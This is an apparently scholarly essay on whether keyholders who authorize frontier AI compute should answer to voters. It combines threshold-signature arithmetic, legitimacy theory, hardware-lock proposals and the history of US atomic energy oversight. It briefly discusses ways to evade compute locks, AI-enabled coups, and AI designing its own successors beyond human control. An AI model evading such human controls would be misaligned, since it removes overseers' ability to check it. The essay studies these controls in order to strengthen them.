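# Should the people who authorize the use of frontier AI compute answer to voters or be insulated from them?

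## What AI compute keyholders would do and three standards for judging their authority

Compute is the processing power that trains and runs AI models. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time and the systems built on them, gets its compute from very large numbers of specialized chips in data centers. Several proposals would divide control of those chips among keyholders, who are people or bodies that each hold a cryptographic key. A large block of compute would run only after enough keyholders had approved. The purpose is to stop any one company, official or faction from using frontier AI on its own authority.

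If voters can choose and dismiss the keyholders, directly or through elected politicians, a party that wins an election could end up controlling every key. But if nobody can dismiss them, a few unelected people decide what some of the most powerful machines in the world may do. Political theorists have argued over the same choice for courts, regulators and central banks, and much of their vocabulary applies here. This section starts with how the lock works, because part of the answer depends on arithmetic.

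### Why the lock goes on the chips

Building an AI model takes data, algorithms and compute. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argued that compute is the easiest of these to govern. Data, algorithms and finished models are files that anyone who has them can copy without taking them from their owner, but chips are physical objects, so their owner can keep other people from using them. Large AI projects are also easy to detect because they often need thousands of specialized chips in one data center, which draw a great deal of power. Inspectors can measure a site's computing power. A few firms also dominate chip design, fabrication and the production of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

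Ownership of the finished chips is also concentrated. The research group Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic, which build some of the most capable models, own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud providers. The largest AI data center it tracked had the equivalent of about 80,000 Nvidia H100 chips in August 2024 and about 300,000 in June 2025. The size of the largest site has doubled roughly every seven months.

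Locking the machines of a handful of owners would therefore control most of the compute that matters for frontier AI. But Sastry and colleagues warn that progress in algorithms and hardware can weaken compute controls, and that some narrow models could be dangerous with little compute. They list multiparty control of risky training runs, which is the keyholder idea, as one of a dozen possible mechanisms, and disagree about which are desirable. They also count the concentration of power among the risks of governing compute. They use "policymaker" to mean any "(ideally legitimate)" authority that could make such rules, including company decision-makers and standard-setting bodies. It is harder to say what would make a keyholder legitimate.

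### How a threshold rule works

Each keyholder has a pair of long numbers: a private key, which stays secret, and a public key, which is stored in the hardware that controls the chips. Someone who wants the compute writes a request listing the chips, the job and the period of use. To approve it, a keyholder uses the private key and the request in a standard calculation that produces a signature. The hardware checks the signature against the public key, and in practice nobody can produce a valid signature without the private key. Changing a single character of the request invalidates every signature on it, so approval for one job cannot be used for another. A serial number and expiry date prevent anyone from reusing an old approval. The hardware unlocks the chips once it has received enough valid signatures.

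Under a threshold rule, which engineers write as k-of-n, at least k of the n keyholders must sign a request to approve it. The cryptography makes forgery very hard, but it doesn't prevent a keyholder from signing a request that should fail or refusing one that should pass. Ensuring that the job that runs matches the approved request is a separate engineering problem.

Suppose a 3-of-5 rule requires at least three of five keyholders to sign a request, and each has a 10% chance of signing an illegitimate one, such as a government's request for AI agents to track its opponents before an election. If the keyholders err independently, so that one's mistake makes another's no more likely, the chance that exactly three sign is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9², or 0.81%, because there are ten ways to pick three signers out of five. The chance is 0.045% for exactly four signers and 0.001% for all five. In total,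 an illegitimate request passes about 0.86% of the time, compared with 10% for a single keyholder.

Now suppose that one elected majority appointed all five keyholders and can replace them, and that they approve an illegitimate request whenever the majority backs it. If the majority does so 10% of the time, the request passes 10% of the time, and the four extra signatures add no protection. A stricter rule does not help, since even a 5-of-5 rule fails 10% of the time. The majority doesn't need to control all five, either. If it controls three, the risk is still 10% under a 3-of-5 rule. Under a 4-of-5 rule, the risk drops to 1.9%, because at least one of the two keyholders outside its control must also wrongly approve the request.

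Acting as a bloc even occasionally makes failure much more likely. If the five keyholders do so in a tenth of cases and act independently in the rest, the 3-of-5 rule fails about 1.8% of the time, twice as often as it would if they always acted independently. The 5-of-5 rule fails about 1% of the time, a thousand times as often as it would with full independence.

Strictness also has a price on the other side. Suppose each keyholder wrongly refuses a proper request 10% of the time. A 5-of-5 rule needs five correct approvals, and the chance of that is 0.9 multiplied by itself five times, about 59%. It therefore blocks about 41% of proper requests. For independent keyholders with both error rates at 10%, the possible rules compare like this:

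| Signatures needed | Illegitimate requests that pass | Proper requests that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

The 10% figure is an illustration, not an estimate of how real keyholders would behave. With other figures, too, it helps if keyholders make their mistakes independently. Elections can turn keyholders into a bloc, but experts can become one too. Five specialists who trained in the same laboratories, depend on the same funders or trust the same safety test may all misjudge the same request. Insulating keyholders from voters therefore does not guarantee that they will judge independently of one another.

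### The default outcome

Sooner or later the keyholders will deadlock, meaning they won't have enough votes to act. The default outcome is whether the compute then keeps running or stops. In the examples above it stops, because the chips stay locked until enough keyholders sign. A designer could just as well let the chips run until three of five keyholders vote to halt them.

This choice determines who gains from deadlock, because under any demanding rule, fewer people are needed to block a decision than to make one. With a k-of-n rule, n − k + 1 keyholders can block action by withholding approval: three under 3-of-5, two under 4-of-5, and one under 5-of-5. If the compute stops by default, those few can halt it, which suits a rival company that wants the chips or an opposition party that hopes to deprive a government program of compute. Under a 5-of-5 rule, any single holdout can also demand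 something in return for signing. If the compute runs by default, deadlock favors whoever is already operating it, probably a large company or the government in office. Where halting requires all five votes, that operator needs only one friendly keyholder to keep the compute running.

So a strict rule can protect the public or the operator, depending on whether compute is off or on by default. If five keyholders are each 10% likely to miss an abuse, requiring all five to approve starting compute lets almost no illegitimate request through, but requiring all five to agree to halt it leaves about 41% of abuses running.

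Empty seats matter for the same reason. If a scheme with a 4-of-5 rule and a stopping default loses one keyholder and nobody appoints a successor, all four who remain must sign every request, and the share of proper requests that fail rises from 8% to 34%. With two seats empty, nothing new can run. Under a running default, with four votes needed to halt, two empty seats would leave the remaining keyholders unable to stop anything. Politicians who control appointments can therefore block approvals or halts by leaving seats empty, even if the law forbids them to dismiss a keyholder.

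A designer can soften the default by making approvals last for some months, so that existing work continues while the keyholders argue over new work. But anyone who prefers the default can then wait for the approvals to expire.

### Input, output and throughput legitimacy

A keyholder who refuses a request may overrule an elected government, and one who approves it may expose millions of people to a risk they never accepted. Why should the government or the public accept these decisions? In *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, the political scientist Fritz Scharpf (1998) treats legitimacy as a matter of arguments that can establish a moral duty to obey collective decisions, even those that go against a person's own preferences. He groups the democratic arguments using Lincoln's phrase about government of, by and for the people.

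Input legitimacy is government "by the people": decisions are binding because they come from the authentic preferences of the people they govern, so obedience is a kind of self-government. Output legitimacy is government "for the people": decisions are binding because they serve the common interest, dealing with problems that people cannot solve individually, through markets or by voluntary cooperation. Elsewhere Scharpf relates the two to governments as "agents" and as "trustees" of the people. An elected keyholder is closer to an agent, and an expert keyholder is closer to a trustee.

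Scharpf argues that, even on the input side, a minority has reason to accept majority rule only if the majority's preferences somehow include the minority's welfare. That assumption fails for hostile majorities, such as those he cites in Nazi Germany and Bosnia, and for majorities that ruthlessly pursue their own interest. To deal with this, he defines output legitimacy to cover what governments must not do as well as what they should achieve. Constitutional rights, independent courts and other checks and balances enforce those limits. A keyholder's power to refuse is a similar device, so an unelected keyholder's veto can have a democratic justification, though only of the output kind.

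Scharpf rates consensus, the alternative to majority rule, highly on input, since people who have consented can hardly complain. It is weak on output because the search for agreement may prevent any effective solution when preferences conflict. A 5-of-5 rule is a consensus rule, and the 41% of proper requests it blocks are a fair illustration of this weakness.

It is also hard to say who "the people" are. A decision can be legitimate in the country that makes it and still harm people in another country, where nobody approved it. Scharpf's example is the effect of the German central bank's interest rates on unemployment in France. Keyholders who answered to one country's voters would raise much the same problem if the AI systems they authorized affected people in many countries, and more elections in that one country would not solve it.

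The political scientist Vivien Schmidt, in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013), proposed throughput legitimacy as the standard for the process between input and output, in which demands become decisions. She judges that process by how effective, accountable, transparent, inclusive and open to consultation with the people it is. For keyholders, this might mean publishing their criteria, giving written reasons for each decision, disclosing financial interests and granting a hearing to people the decision could harm.

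Schmidt's most useful claim is that good throughput can't make up for thin participation or mediocre results, though participation and results can make up for each other. A corrupt or incompetent process, however, discredits both. One of her cases is the European Commission under Jacques Santer in the 1990s. Commissioner Édith Cresson signed a large contract for her personal dentist to do research on HIV, and such scandals overshadowed the Commission's successful negotiations ahead of the euro and the enlargement of the European Union. If a keyholder were caught selling a signature, the scandal would probably overshadow a compute scheme's good technical record in the same way.

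Jens Steffek (2019), in *The limits of proceduralism*, objects to the whole idea. He finds its boundaries unclear and argues that it "lends itself to apologetic uses" when theorists tailor it to technocratic bodies outside majority control. An unelected body could publish its minutes, hold consultations, and score well on a standard designed for bodies of its type without ever having to justify its power. On this view, good procedure cannot replace authorization by the governed. Steffek also doubts that popular discontent with European governance has much to do with procedure.

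Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, concede much of this. They answer that throughput complements good output and adequate input but does not substitute for either. It helps expose faults that a fair election or a good result can hide. They also distinguish two senses of accountability. Voters hold officials accountable at elections, which is input, and officials give reasons for their decisions in a public forum, which is throughput. A keyholder could answer to voters without explaining decisions publicly, or the reverse. Disclosure is weaker still, since an official can publish everything and face no consequences.

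The reply preserves the concept but concedes Steffek's main point. A keyholder cannot earn the right to hold a key by following good procedures when using it. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about technology companies. Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, can make those decisions less arbitrary, but it cannot show why Meta should have such power over public speech. Abiri writes that "procedural polish cannot substitute for public authorship," which would also apply to any company that appointed its own keyholders.

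Strebel, Kübler and Marcinkowski (2019), in *The importance of input and output legitimacy in democratic governance*, tested what citizens care about in an experiment with 5,000 people in eight metropolitan areas of France, Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Respondents chose between governing arrangements that varied at random in participation, procedure, results and formal powers. Results mattered most. Participation and good procedure also raised support, largely regardless of results, which is in tension with Schmidt's view that the public hardly notices good process. Participation mattered somewhat more when the body had a high level of formal authority, but procedure did not. Keyholders who could halt frontier AI would have a great deal of formal authority, so the finding weakly supports giving voters some say. The effect was modest, though, and metropolitan government is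 very different from control over AI data centers.

### One elected keyholder and one expert keyholder

Two hypothetical keyholders receive the same government request for a large block of compute to run AI agents that check welfare claims for fraud. Some of the paperwork suggests that the agents will also compile files on journalists. One keyholder won a four-year term on the governing party's ticket. The other is a computer security specialist appointed to a single twelve-year term with removal protection, which permits dismissal only for stated causes such as neglect or misconduct.

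The elected keyholder does much better on input, because voters chose this person and can choose another. But the advantage is smaller than it looks, because an election settles many issues at once, few voters will follow compute approvals, and a mandate from the governing party's supporters is poor evidence that the journalists consent. The expert has only an indirect mandate, through the legislature that created the post.

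The output standard seems to favor the expert, who is more likely to understand what the agents could do with the data and has no political party to disappoint. But knowing how a system works is different from knowing whether the public interest requires it, and nobody can easily check how well either keyholder has done. A refused request leaves no record of what the compute would have achieved. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026), a survey of theories of authority, describes Joseph Raz's view that an authority is legitimate when following it helps people act on reasons they already have. Raz requires that those people be able to evaluate its performance for themselves. Keyholders who ruled on a few very large requests a year might take decades to build a record that anyone could evaluate.

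The elected and expert keyholders differ less on throughput. Either could publish reasons, hear the journalists' side and disclose conflicts of interest. The elected keyholder may have settled the matter with party leaders before any hearing begins. The expert can listen with a more open mind, but if the expert's reasons are bad, critics can do little except complain, because the expert is protected from removal. Schmidt and Wood call the European Central Bank's appearances before the European Parliament a thin kind of accountability because the Parliament can question the bank but cannot impose sanctions on it.

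### The dilemma

One can argue that keyholders should answer to voters while accepting that experts would often decide better. David Estlund, whose argument Rost summarizes, calls it the "expert/boss fallacy" to infer a right to rule from superior knowledge. A doctor may know what a patient needs and still have no right to force the treatment. In Philip Pettit's theory of freedom, people are unfree whenever someone has an uncontrolled capacity to interfere with them, even if that person is kind and never uses it. Insulated keyholders, whom elected politicians cannot direct, punish or replace over a decision, would have such a capacity over a technology on which jobs, security and government may come to depend. Robert Dahl also doubted that any identifiable group has the knowledge and virtue it would need to rule as guardians.

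Keyholders insulated from voters could also be captured, meaning that some other interest controls them despite their nominal independence. Experts on frontier AI may have worked for the companies whose requests they judge, or may hope to. If those companies captured the keyholders, voters would have no ordinary way to undo it.

The case for insulated keyholders does not depend on experts being wise either. A lock on compute is meant to stop people in power from using AI illegitimately. If those people choose and replace the keyholders, the lock fails when it is needed, and the risk in the worked example is 10% instead of 0.9%. The usual remedy for bad government is the next election, but that may be too late if the government has already used AI to watch opponents, flood the public with propaganda or otherwise make the election hard to lose.

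Democracies already insulate some decisions from politicians. Moravcsik and Sangiovanni, in *On Democracy and “Public Interest” in the EU*, cite Scharpf's list of areas in which all advanced democracies delegate for good reasons: constitutional adjudication, central banking, criminal prosecution and technical administration. Scharpf later gave output legitimacy priority over input legitimacy, while acknowledging that some colleagues thought even ranking them equally distorted the democratic principle.

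Schmidt's explanation of why people accept such bodies, however, complicates the case for insulation. National courts and regulators work in what she calls the "shadow of politics" because elected politicians created them and could change them or reverse their decisions. Rost likewise says that delegation works because the legislature or the electorate can monitor the delegate, assess its performance and take the power back. Acceptance of keyholders therefore seems to require that a majority can rewrite the scheme, but the scheme protects people only if the current majority can't do so in time to get the request it wants approved. A majority that could replace the keyholders within a week would effectively hold the keys. Requiring it to win two elections first would prevent that, but could leave its voters stuck with bad keyholders for years.

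## Published proposals for shared control of AI compute

Most people who have proposed shared keys for AI compute were worried about reckless companies, terrorists or rival countries, not about an elected majority in their own country. They wrote in much more detail about how many signatures a chip should need than about who should choose the signers.

### Who would hold the keys

Sastry and colleagues, in their survey of compute governance, describe giving several parties digital "votes" and "vetoes" over the riskiest training runs and the riskiest uses of finished models. Chips would start a job only after every party had signed it. They cite the permissive action link as a precedent, a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon unusable until more than one authorized person takes part. Government regulators, independent auditors or an international body could hold the signing keys. Sastry and colleagues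 want these keyholders to have incentives to judge risk accurately, but do not say who would appoint them or what would justify dismissing one.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, proposed a lock on industrial AI hardware in *d/acc* (2025), an essay on speeding up defensive technologies. A trusted chip in the hardware would need a signature every week from each of three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military affiliation. The essay does not name the bodies. The lock would make it possible to cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for a year or two if AI came close to causing a catastrophe. Buterin would try legal liability for AI harms first and use the lock only if liability proved too weak.

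The most detailed design, in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. This "guarantee processor" could require a current operating license to work. Depending on how its makers set it up, the license might need a signature from any one of a set of governments, a majority of them or all of them.

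In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that national regulators first require notice of very large training runs, then risk assessments. They might eventually require approval for each run in advance, as regulators already do for some dangerous biological experiments and for rocket launches. An international agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would check the regulators' work, and countries without a certified system could not import advanced chips. According to Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Belfield also describes a cryptographic version in which all parties must approve a large run before it begins.

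### One switch for everyone or a license for each user

Under Buterin's proposal, one set of signatures would cover every device, so the three bodies holding the keys would have no practical way to shut down a university's data center while keeping an army's running. Buterin thinks armed forces are the most likely cause of an AI catastrophe and expects any ordinary safety law to exempt them. But all-or-nothing control is almost useless against smaller abuses. If a government used AI agents to compile files on journalists, the three bodies would surely let the agents continue, because stopping them would mean stopping nearly all industrial AI in the world.

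A license for a particular user or job could stop those agents, but it also lets the signers punish a critic, a competitor or a disfavored country. To limit this, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests accepting a license from any one of several major states, so that chips would stop only if all of them refused. This protects chip owners against a hostile foreign government, but it does little for citizens whose own government holds a key, since that government could license its own surveillance program. If every state had to sign, no government could act alone, but any foreign government could turn off a hospital's chips by refusing to sign.

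Fixed rules could replace only some of the signers' judgment. Aarne and Petrie discuss putting general rules in the chips' software, for example a ban on training above a certain size unless the model passes safety checks. The same rules would apply to everyone, and changing them would require the consent of the participating states. But a chip can't detect what people will do with its results, so someone still has to decide whether to trust the user. As Petrie and colleagues point out, a search for flaws in a computer system looks the same whether the user plans to repair them or exploit them.

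A more promising limit on the signers is a baseline of uses that are always allowed, which Aarne and Petrie compare to a bill of rights. If a license or set of rules expired, the chips would still work in small clusters and run jobs already approved as safe. The signers could then stop frontier work without controlling all computing. However, nobody could reliably force owners to install corrections to the baseline, so a loophole might be permanent. Aarne and Petrie doubt that early versions of the hardware could include such a baseline.

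### What happens when keyholders disagree

A data center's owner controls what information reaches the chips and could block a message telling them to stop. Petrie and colleagues therefore regard expiring licenses, which stop the chips unless a new license arrives, as the only reliable off switch. This limits designers' choice of default, but a designer who wants compute to keep running by default can let any one keyholder's signature renew the license, so that the chips stop only if every keyholder refuses.

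Buterin's proposal and that of Sastry and colleagues both require unanimous approval, so one missing signature is enough to stop the compute. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that shared control, while it prevents one reckless actor from imposing a risk on everyone, could also "concentrate enormous power in the hands of every party" with a veto. They add that other schemes giving many stakeholders a veto have sometimes blocked progress toward the goals they were meant to serve.

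Aarne and Petrie try to keep the veto while limiting the damage it can do. Suppose the keyholders are the United States, China and the European Union, and each version of the rules lasts three months. All three must sign a new version, but any two can extend the old one, so a single holdout can block new rules without shutting down the chips. If two refuse to extend it, however, every chip locks when the term ends, and those two can demand concessions from the third. Allowing any one keyholder to extend the rules would remove this threat, but after all three had agreed to a stricter rule, one could secretly extend the old rule and keep using it in some of its own data centers.

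In Sastry and colleagues' proposal, keyholders approve computing jobs. If approval must be unanimous, any keyholder can block a job, so the most cautious one sets the level of risk. Aarne and Petrie's proposal requires approval for new restrictions instead, so under unanimity the most risk-tolerant keyholder sets the level of risk by blocking restrictions.

In the worst case Aarne and Petrie consider, a state secretly learns to bypass the lock on its own chips and could then disable everyone else's by refusing to sign any renewal. Partly because of such risks, they think an agreement would probably be more stable if chips only proved how their owners had used them and nobody could switch them off remotely. A treaty could also limit compute without requiring anyone to approve individual jobs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher,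 Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict the scale of AI training. Both approaches avoid creating keyholders, but they rely on governments to punish violations, which helps little when a government is the violator.

### Whether outsiders could see the signatures

Buterin proposes an optional safeguard against secret approvals. The chips could require proof that the keyholders' signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public ledger that nobody can alter unnoticed.

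Without a requirement like this, secret approvals are hard to rule out. A license is proof that someone issued it, but Petrie and colleagues note that it is harder to prove that no license exists for a given device. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each private key inside a secure processor that numbers or dates everything it signs, which might prevent a keyholder from approving two conflicting sets of rules. They leave the details to future research.

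A published signature shows that a keyholder approved a request, but not whether the approval was reasonable. To judge a training run, the keyholders need detailed information about it, some of which may be personal or commercially sensitive. Sastry and colleagues would limit what the keyholders see and perhaps use zero-knowledge proofs, which establish that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. A company might use one to prove that a run stayed below a size limit without disclosing its methods. The public would probably see even less than the keyholders, so publishing signatures would satisfy only a small part of the throughput standard.

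### Technical readiness in 2026

Nobody has built a system that requires several parties to approve a training run. In April 2026 Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms for governing compute on a four-step scale and put multiparty control of training runs in the lowest category, "speculative," with no prototype. The open questions included how to manage the keys, what to do when a signatory does not respond, how much delay the approvals would add and how to select the signatories.

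It is much easier to make a chip check a signature than to protect the mechanism from a government that has the chips and years to work on them. One design that Ansari reviews would scatter 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, each using about 40,000 transistors to verify a license. Together the blocks would take up less than 1% of an Nvidia H100. Another design would slow an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal performance, much as an existing Intel product withholds features until the customer has a license.

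Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, and that the new chips would take another four years to spread widely. Even if the firms had started in April 2026, the controls would not be widespread until sometime between late 2031 and 2034. By then the controls might cover less of the training that matters, because dangerous training may not have to happen in a few large buildings. Ansari reports that startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines spread across continents, using ordinary internet connections, though those models are small by frontier standards.

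Some people in the industry want such tools. Fortune (2026) reported in July that staff of rival AI companies had signed a statement asking Washington to support an international effort to build technical and governance tools that would help the world "pace" AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down at that point. They were particularly concerned about AI that designs its own successors faster than people can understand or control.

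Ansari's main doubt about remote shutdown is that many states would refuse to let anyone else disable their chips. Sharing that power among several countries might reassure them, but Ansari finds that nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail.

### Choosing and replacing the keyholders

Engineers can't decide by themselves who should hold the keys, and it would be unfair to expect a paper on chip security to design a system of government, but some of the technical choices have political consequences.

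If governments hold the keys, voters in a democracy can replace their own country's keyholder by changing the government, but under a majority or unanimity rule, no one can gain enough keys to approve a request by winning a single election. That is an advantage over a system in which one national majority appoints all five keyholders. But it protects citizens only if foreign governments care how their state treats them, and they cannot vote out a foreign government that trades its approval for a favor. Some of the governments may not hold free elections. Aarne and Petrie expect the keys to go to states with bargaining power. Smaller countries might share a key, and under a voting system some multinational companies might have enough leverage to negotiate a vote.

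Aarne and Petrie also briefly consider dividing a state's votes among several independent representatives. They expect states would press those representatives to vote as a bloc, which would undo the benefit of having several. The usual legal defense against such pressure is to protect representatives from removal, which a chip cannot do.

The most relevant recommendations on abuse within a single country come from Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They worry that a political leader or company chief with exclusive access to advanced AI could seize power without the many people whose help coups have required until now. They want developers to share powerful capabilities with several independent parties. They also want governments to build technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive, buy military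 AI from more than one supplier, and make sure that no single person can direct enough of it to stage a coup. The same reasoning would favor giving the legislature its own key, at least when different parties control the legislature and the executive.

Removing a keyholder also requires making the chips reject that keyholder's signature, because a dismissed official who has kept a copy of the private key can go on signing until they do. In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, the chips receive the keyholders' public keys during assembly, and every keyholder must sign any later change to the software. Unless the designers add a separate way to change the list of keys, a keyholder could block its own removal by refusing to sign.

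A state that makes its own chips could leave the scheme gradually by producing new ones without the lock. Aarne and Petrie see this slow exit as a safeguard because it would give other states time to react. It would also help at home, because a new majority could eventually withdraw from a scheme that its voters rejected, but not in time to push through its next request. Countries that cannot make advanced chips could not leave this way, and so far no country has the entire supply chain within its borders.

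## Atomic weapons and energy in the United States after 1945

When the Second World War ended, the United States had a bomb that could destroy a city but no law on who should control it. The army had run the wartime project, and Congress had funded it through sums hidden in several agencies' budgets. Four committee chairmen approved those sums on behalf of colleagues who knew nothing about the project. In 1946 Congress had to design a permanent system of control.

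Sastry and colleagues cite the lock on nuclear weapons as a precedent for shared compute keys. The institutions that developed around the weapons are at least as useful a precedent. Congress put appointed officials in charge and had a small group of elected politicians oversee them closely.

### The commission and the joint committee

The War Department drafted the first major bill, which would have kept the military closely involved in atomic energy. The White House turned against it partly because it severely limited the president's power to dismiss the commissioners, according to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* (2004), which examined the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy as a model for overseeing intelligence. A rival bill from Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut, as first introduced, gave control to civilians whom the president could remove.

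McMahon's bill became the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, in which Congress admitted that nobody could yet determine how civilian atomic energy would affect society, the economy or politics. The act created the Atomic Energy Commission, with five civilian members, and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine senators and nine representatives. No party could hold more than five of either chamber's nine seats on the committee, but this was a weak limit, since a party with five from each chamber would have ten of the 18 votes and could carry any motion by itself.

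The act required the commission to keep the joint committee "fully and currently informed," so members heard about plans while they could still change them. Most congressional committees learn of a decision after an agency has made it. In 1954 Congress extended the reporting duty to the Defense Department's atomic work. The joint committee had about 20 staff, while the law allowed most committees ten. Its staff held security clearances, so members did not have to rely on the commission's experts to explain secret material.

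The committee had unusual control over legislation too. Every bill mainly about atomic energy went to it, and it sent matching bills to both chambers. If the chambers passed different versions, members of the joint committee negotiated the compromise. From 1951 it also had what the Congressional Research Service calls a legislative veto, a way for Congress to block executive action without passing a law. For example, the commission had to submit its plan to the committee 30 days before sharing restricted atomic data with another country. The committee seldom needed to block anything, because the commission usually settled matters with it in advance.

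Other members of Congress saw very little of this. Senator Stuart Symington served on the Armed Services Committee for 18 years without learning how many atomic weapons the country had or where they were. He found out after he joined the joint committee in 1971.

### The hydrogen bomb decision

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Within weeks Lewis Strauss, one of the five commissioners, urged an intensive effort to build a hydrogen bomb, then known as "the Super." Such a bomb uses an atomic bomb to ignite hydrogen fuel, and adding fuel makes the explosion larger, with no natural limit. The commission expected the Super to be 100 to 1,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

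The commission consulted its scientific advisers, a panel under J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. The General Advisory Committee (1949) gave the hydrogen bomb a better than even chance of working within five years, but all eight members present opposed an all-out effort to develop it. Six wanted an unqualified commitment not to develop it, because using it would involve "a decision to slaughter a vast number of civilians." The physicists Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi wanted the United States to invite other countries to join it in pledging not to develop the weapon. They thought any country close to having it would have to test it, and that others could probably detect the test.

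The commissioners split 3–2. Their chairman, David Lilienthal (1949), set out their views in a memorandum to President Truman, now printed in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*. Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth advised against developing the bomb at that time. Gordon Dean and Strauss preferred to approach the Soviet government secretly about arms control first, and to develop it if that failed and the military agreed.

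The commissioners nevertheless agreed that President Truman should decide. The commission ordinarily chose which new weapons to develop after consulting the Defense Department, but it left this choice to him because the consequences were so large. All five commissioners also told him that public discussion was unavoidable, necessary and desirable.

The joint committee pressed for the hydrogen bomb. Lilienthal warned Truman in a memorandum that members had returned from the laboratories eager for an immediate program. McMahon, by then the committee's chairman, wrote Truman a long letter rebutting opponents of a "crash" effort. Strauss also wrote to Truman, arguing that the country must be "as completely armed as any possible enemy" (*Letter to President Harry S Truman*, Atomic Archive).

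McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, reconstructed what followed in The New York Review of Books in 1982. Truman insisted on keeping secret even the fact that the hydrogen bomb was under consideration. A senator mentioned it on television on November 1, 1949, and almost nobody noticed for nearly three weeks. When newspaper columnists began to write about it in January, Truman hurried to decide before a public debate could start. He had asked Lilienthal and the secretaries of state and defense to advise him, and on January 31, 1950, they brought him a two-page recommendation to proceed. The meeting lasted seven minutes. Without reading the supporting analysis, Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, heard that they could, and said there was no choice.

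The public learned the result the same day. In a statement quoted by the Nuclear Museum, Truman said only that he had told the commission to "continue its work" on atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. In a letter to Lilienthal the same day, preserved in the President's Secretary's Files, he also ordered officials to stop releasing information on the subject. A secret order in March called for an all-out effort.

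### Was the decision legitimate?

Truman seems to have had the stronger claim to input legitimacy, since he had won the 1948 election and the appointed commissioners themselves thought the choice was his. But the bomb had not come up in that election, and he made sure to decide before voters could weigh in. They could punish him afterwards only for a decision they could not undo, and he did not run again. The joint committee's leaders were also keener on the bomb than most of the commissioners, which counts against the expectation that elected officials will restrain a dangerous technology. This is weak evidence about voters, though, because nobody asked them.

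Scholars still disagree about the advice. The physicist Herbert York, in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, concluded that the advisers had been basically correct. He calculated that even if the United States had done nothing until the first Soviet hydrogen test, it would have had time to catch up, with a far larger stock of ordinary atomic bombs to protect it meanwhile. Bundy accepted this as a technical argument but thought that no president could have survived the political damage of an apparent Soviet lead. The advisers had also doubted that the Soviet Union would have the weapon within a decade, but it tested one in less than four years.

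Bundy was more bothered that Truman never considered a ban on testing hydrogen bombs, which he might have developed from Fermi and Rabi's proposal. Nobody asked the two physicists to elaborate. Bundy admitted that Stalin might well have refused a ban, but the bad process probably made the result worse by keeping an option from Truman.

The decision process was poor in other ways. The scientists kept quiet, as instructed, while supporters of the hydrogen bomb lobbied the Pentagon and the White House. George Kennan, who advised the secretary of state on the policy, didn't know how many atomic bombs the country already had. To the government's credit, both sides had put their reasons in writing, and critics could check the arguments once the government released the advisers' report in the 1970s. Requiring the people who authorize frontier AI compute to record their reasons at the time, for publication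 years later, would help historians but would not let voters correct a mistake in time.

In 1954, at hearings on whether Oppenheimer could keep his security clearance, the charges included his advice against the hydrogen bomb. The commission, with Strauss now its chairman, revoked the clearance. Protecting keyholders from dismissal may therefore not be enough to insulate them. The government may still be able to cut off their access to secrets, and a keyholder who cannot read a request has little basis for refusing it.

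### Why Congress abolished the joint committee

The joint committee had nearly everything reformers usually ask for in an overseer, including expert staff, early information, members from both parties and enough power to make an agency listen. It still failed as a check on the nuclear program because its members wanted the program to grow.

Harold Green and Allen Rosenthal, in a 1961 study cited by the Congressional Research Service, thought that the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's "positive sense of mission" distinguished it from other committees more than its unusual structure did. In its early years, the committee defended the Atomic Energy Commission against critics elsewhere in Congress. Later, it approved John McCone as the commission's chairman only after he promised to run the agency in line with its views. Representative Craig Hosmer, a committee member, complained in 1960 that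 the committee and the commission were unclear about which of them decided what. Senator Stuart Symington was shocked by how much influence Admiral Hyman Rickover had within the committee, which supported his costly nuclear submarines.

Personal ties also linked the commission to its overseers. Power Magazine's *Too Dumb to Meter, Part 4* notes that Gordon Dean, who became the commission's chairman in 1950, had been McMahon's law partner. This makes it hard to see McMahon as a distant overseer, though it does not prove anything improper.

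By the 1970s, commercial reactors had made nuclear safety and waste ordinary political issues. Critics objected that the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated it, and in 1974 Congress replaced it with two agencies, one for regulation and one for research and development. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy drew similar criticism, and in 1976 the advocacy group Common Cause called it a "huckster for the nuclear power industry." Congress abolished the committee in 1977.

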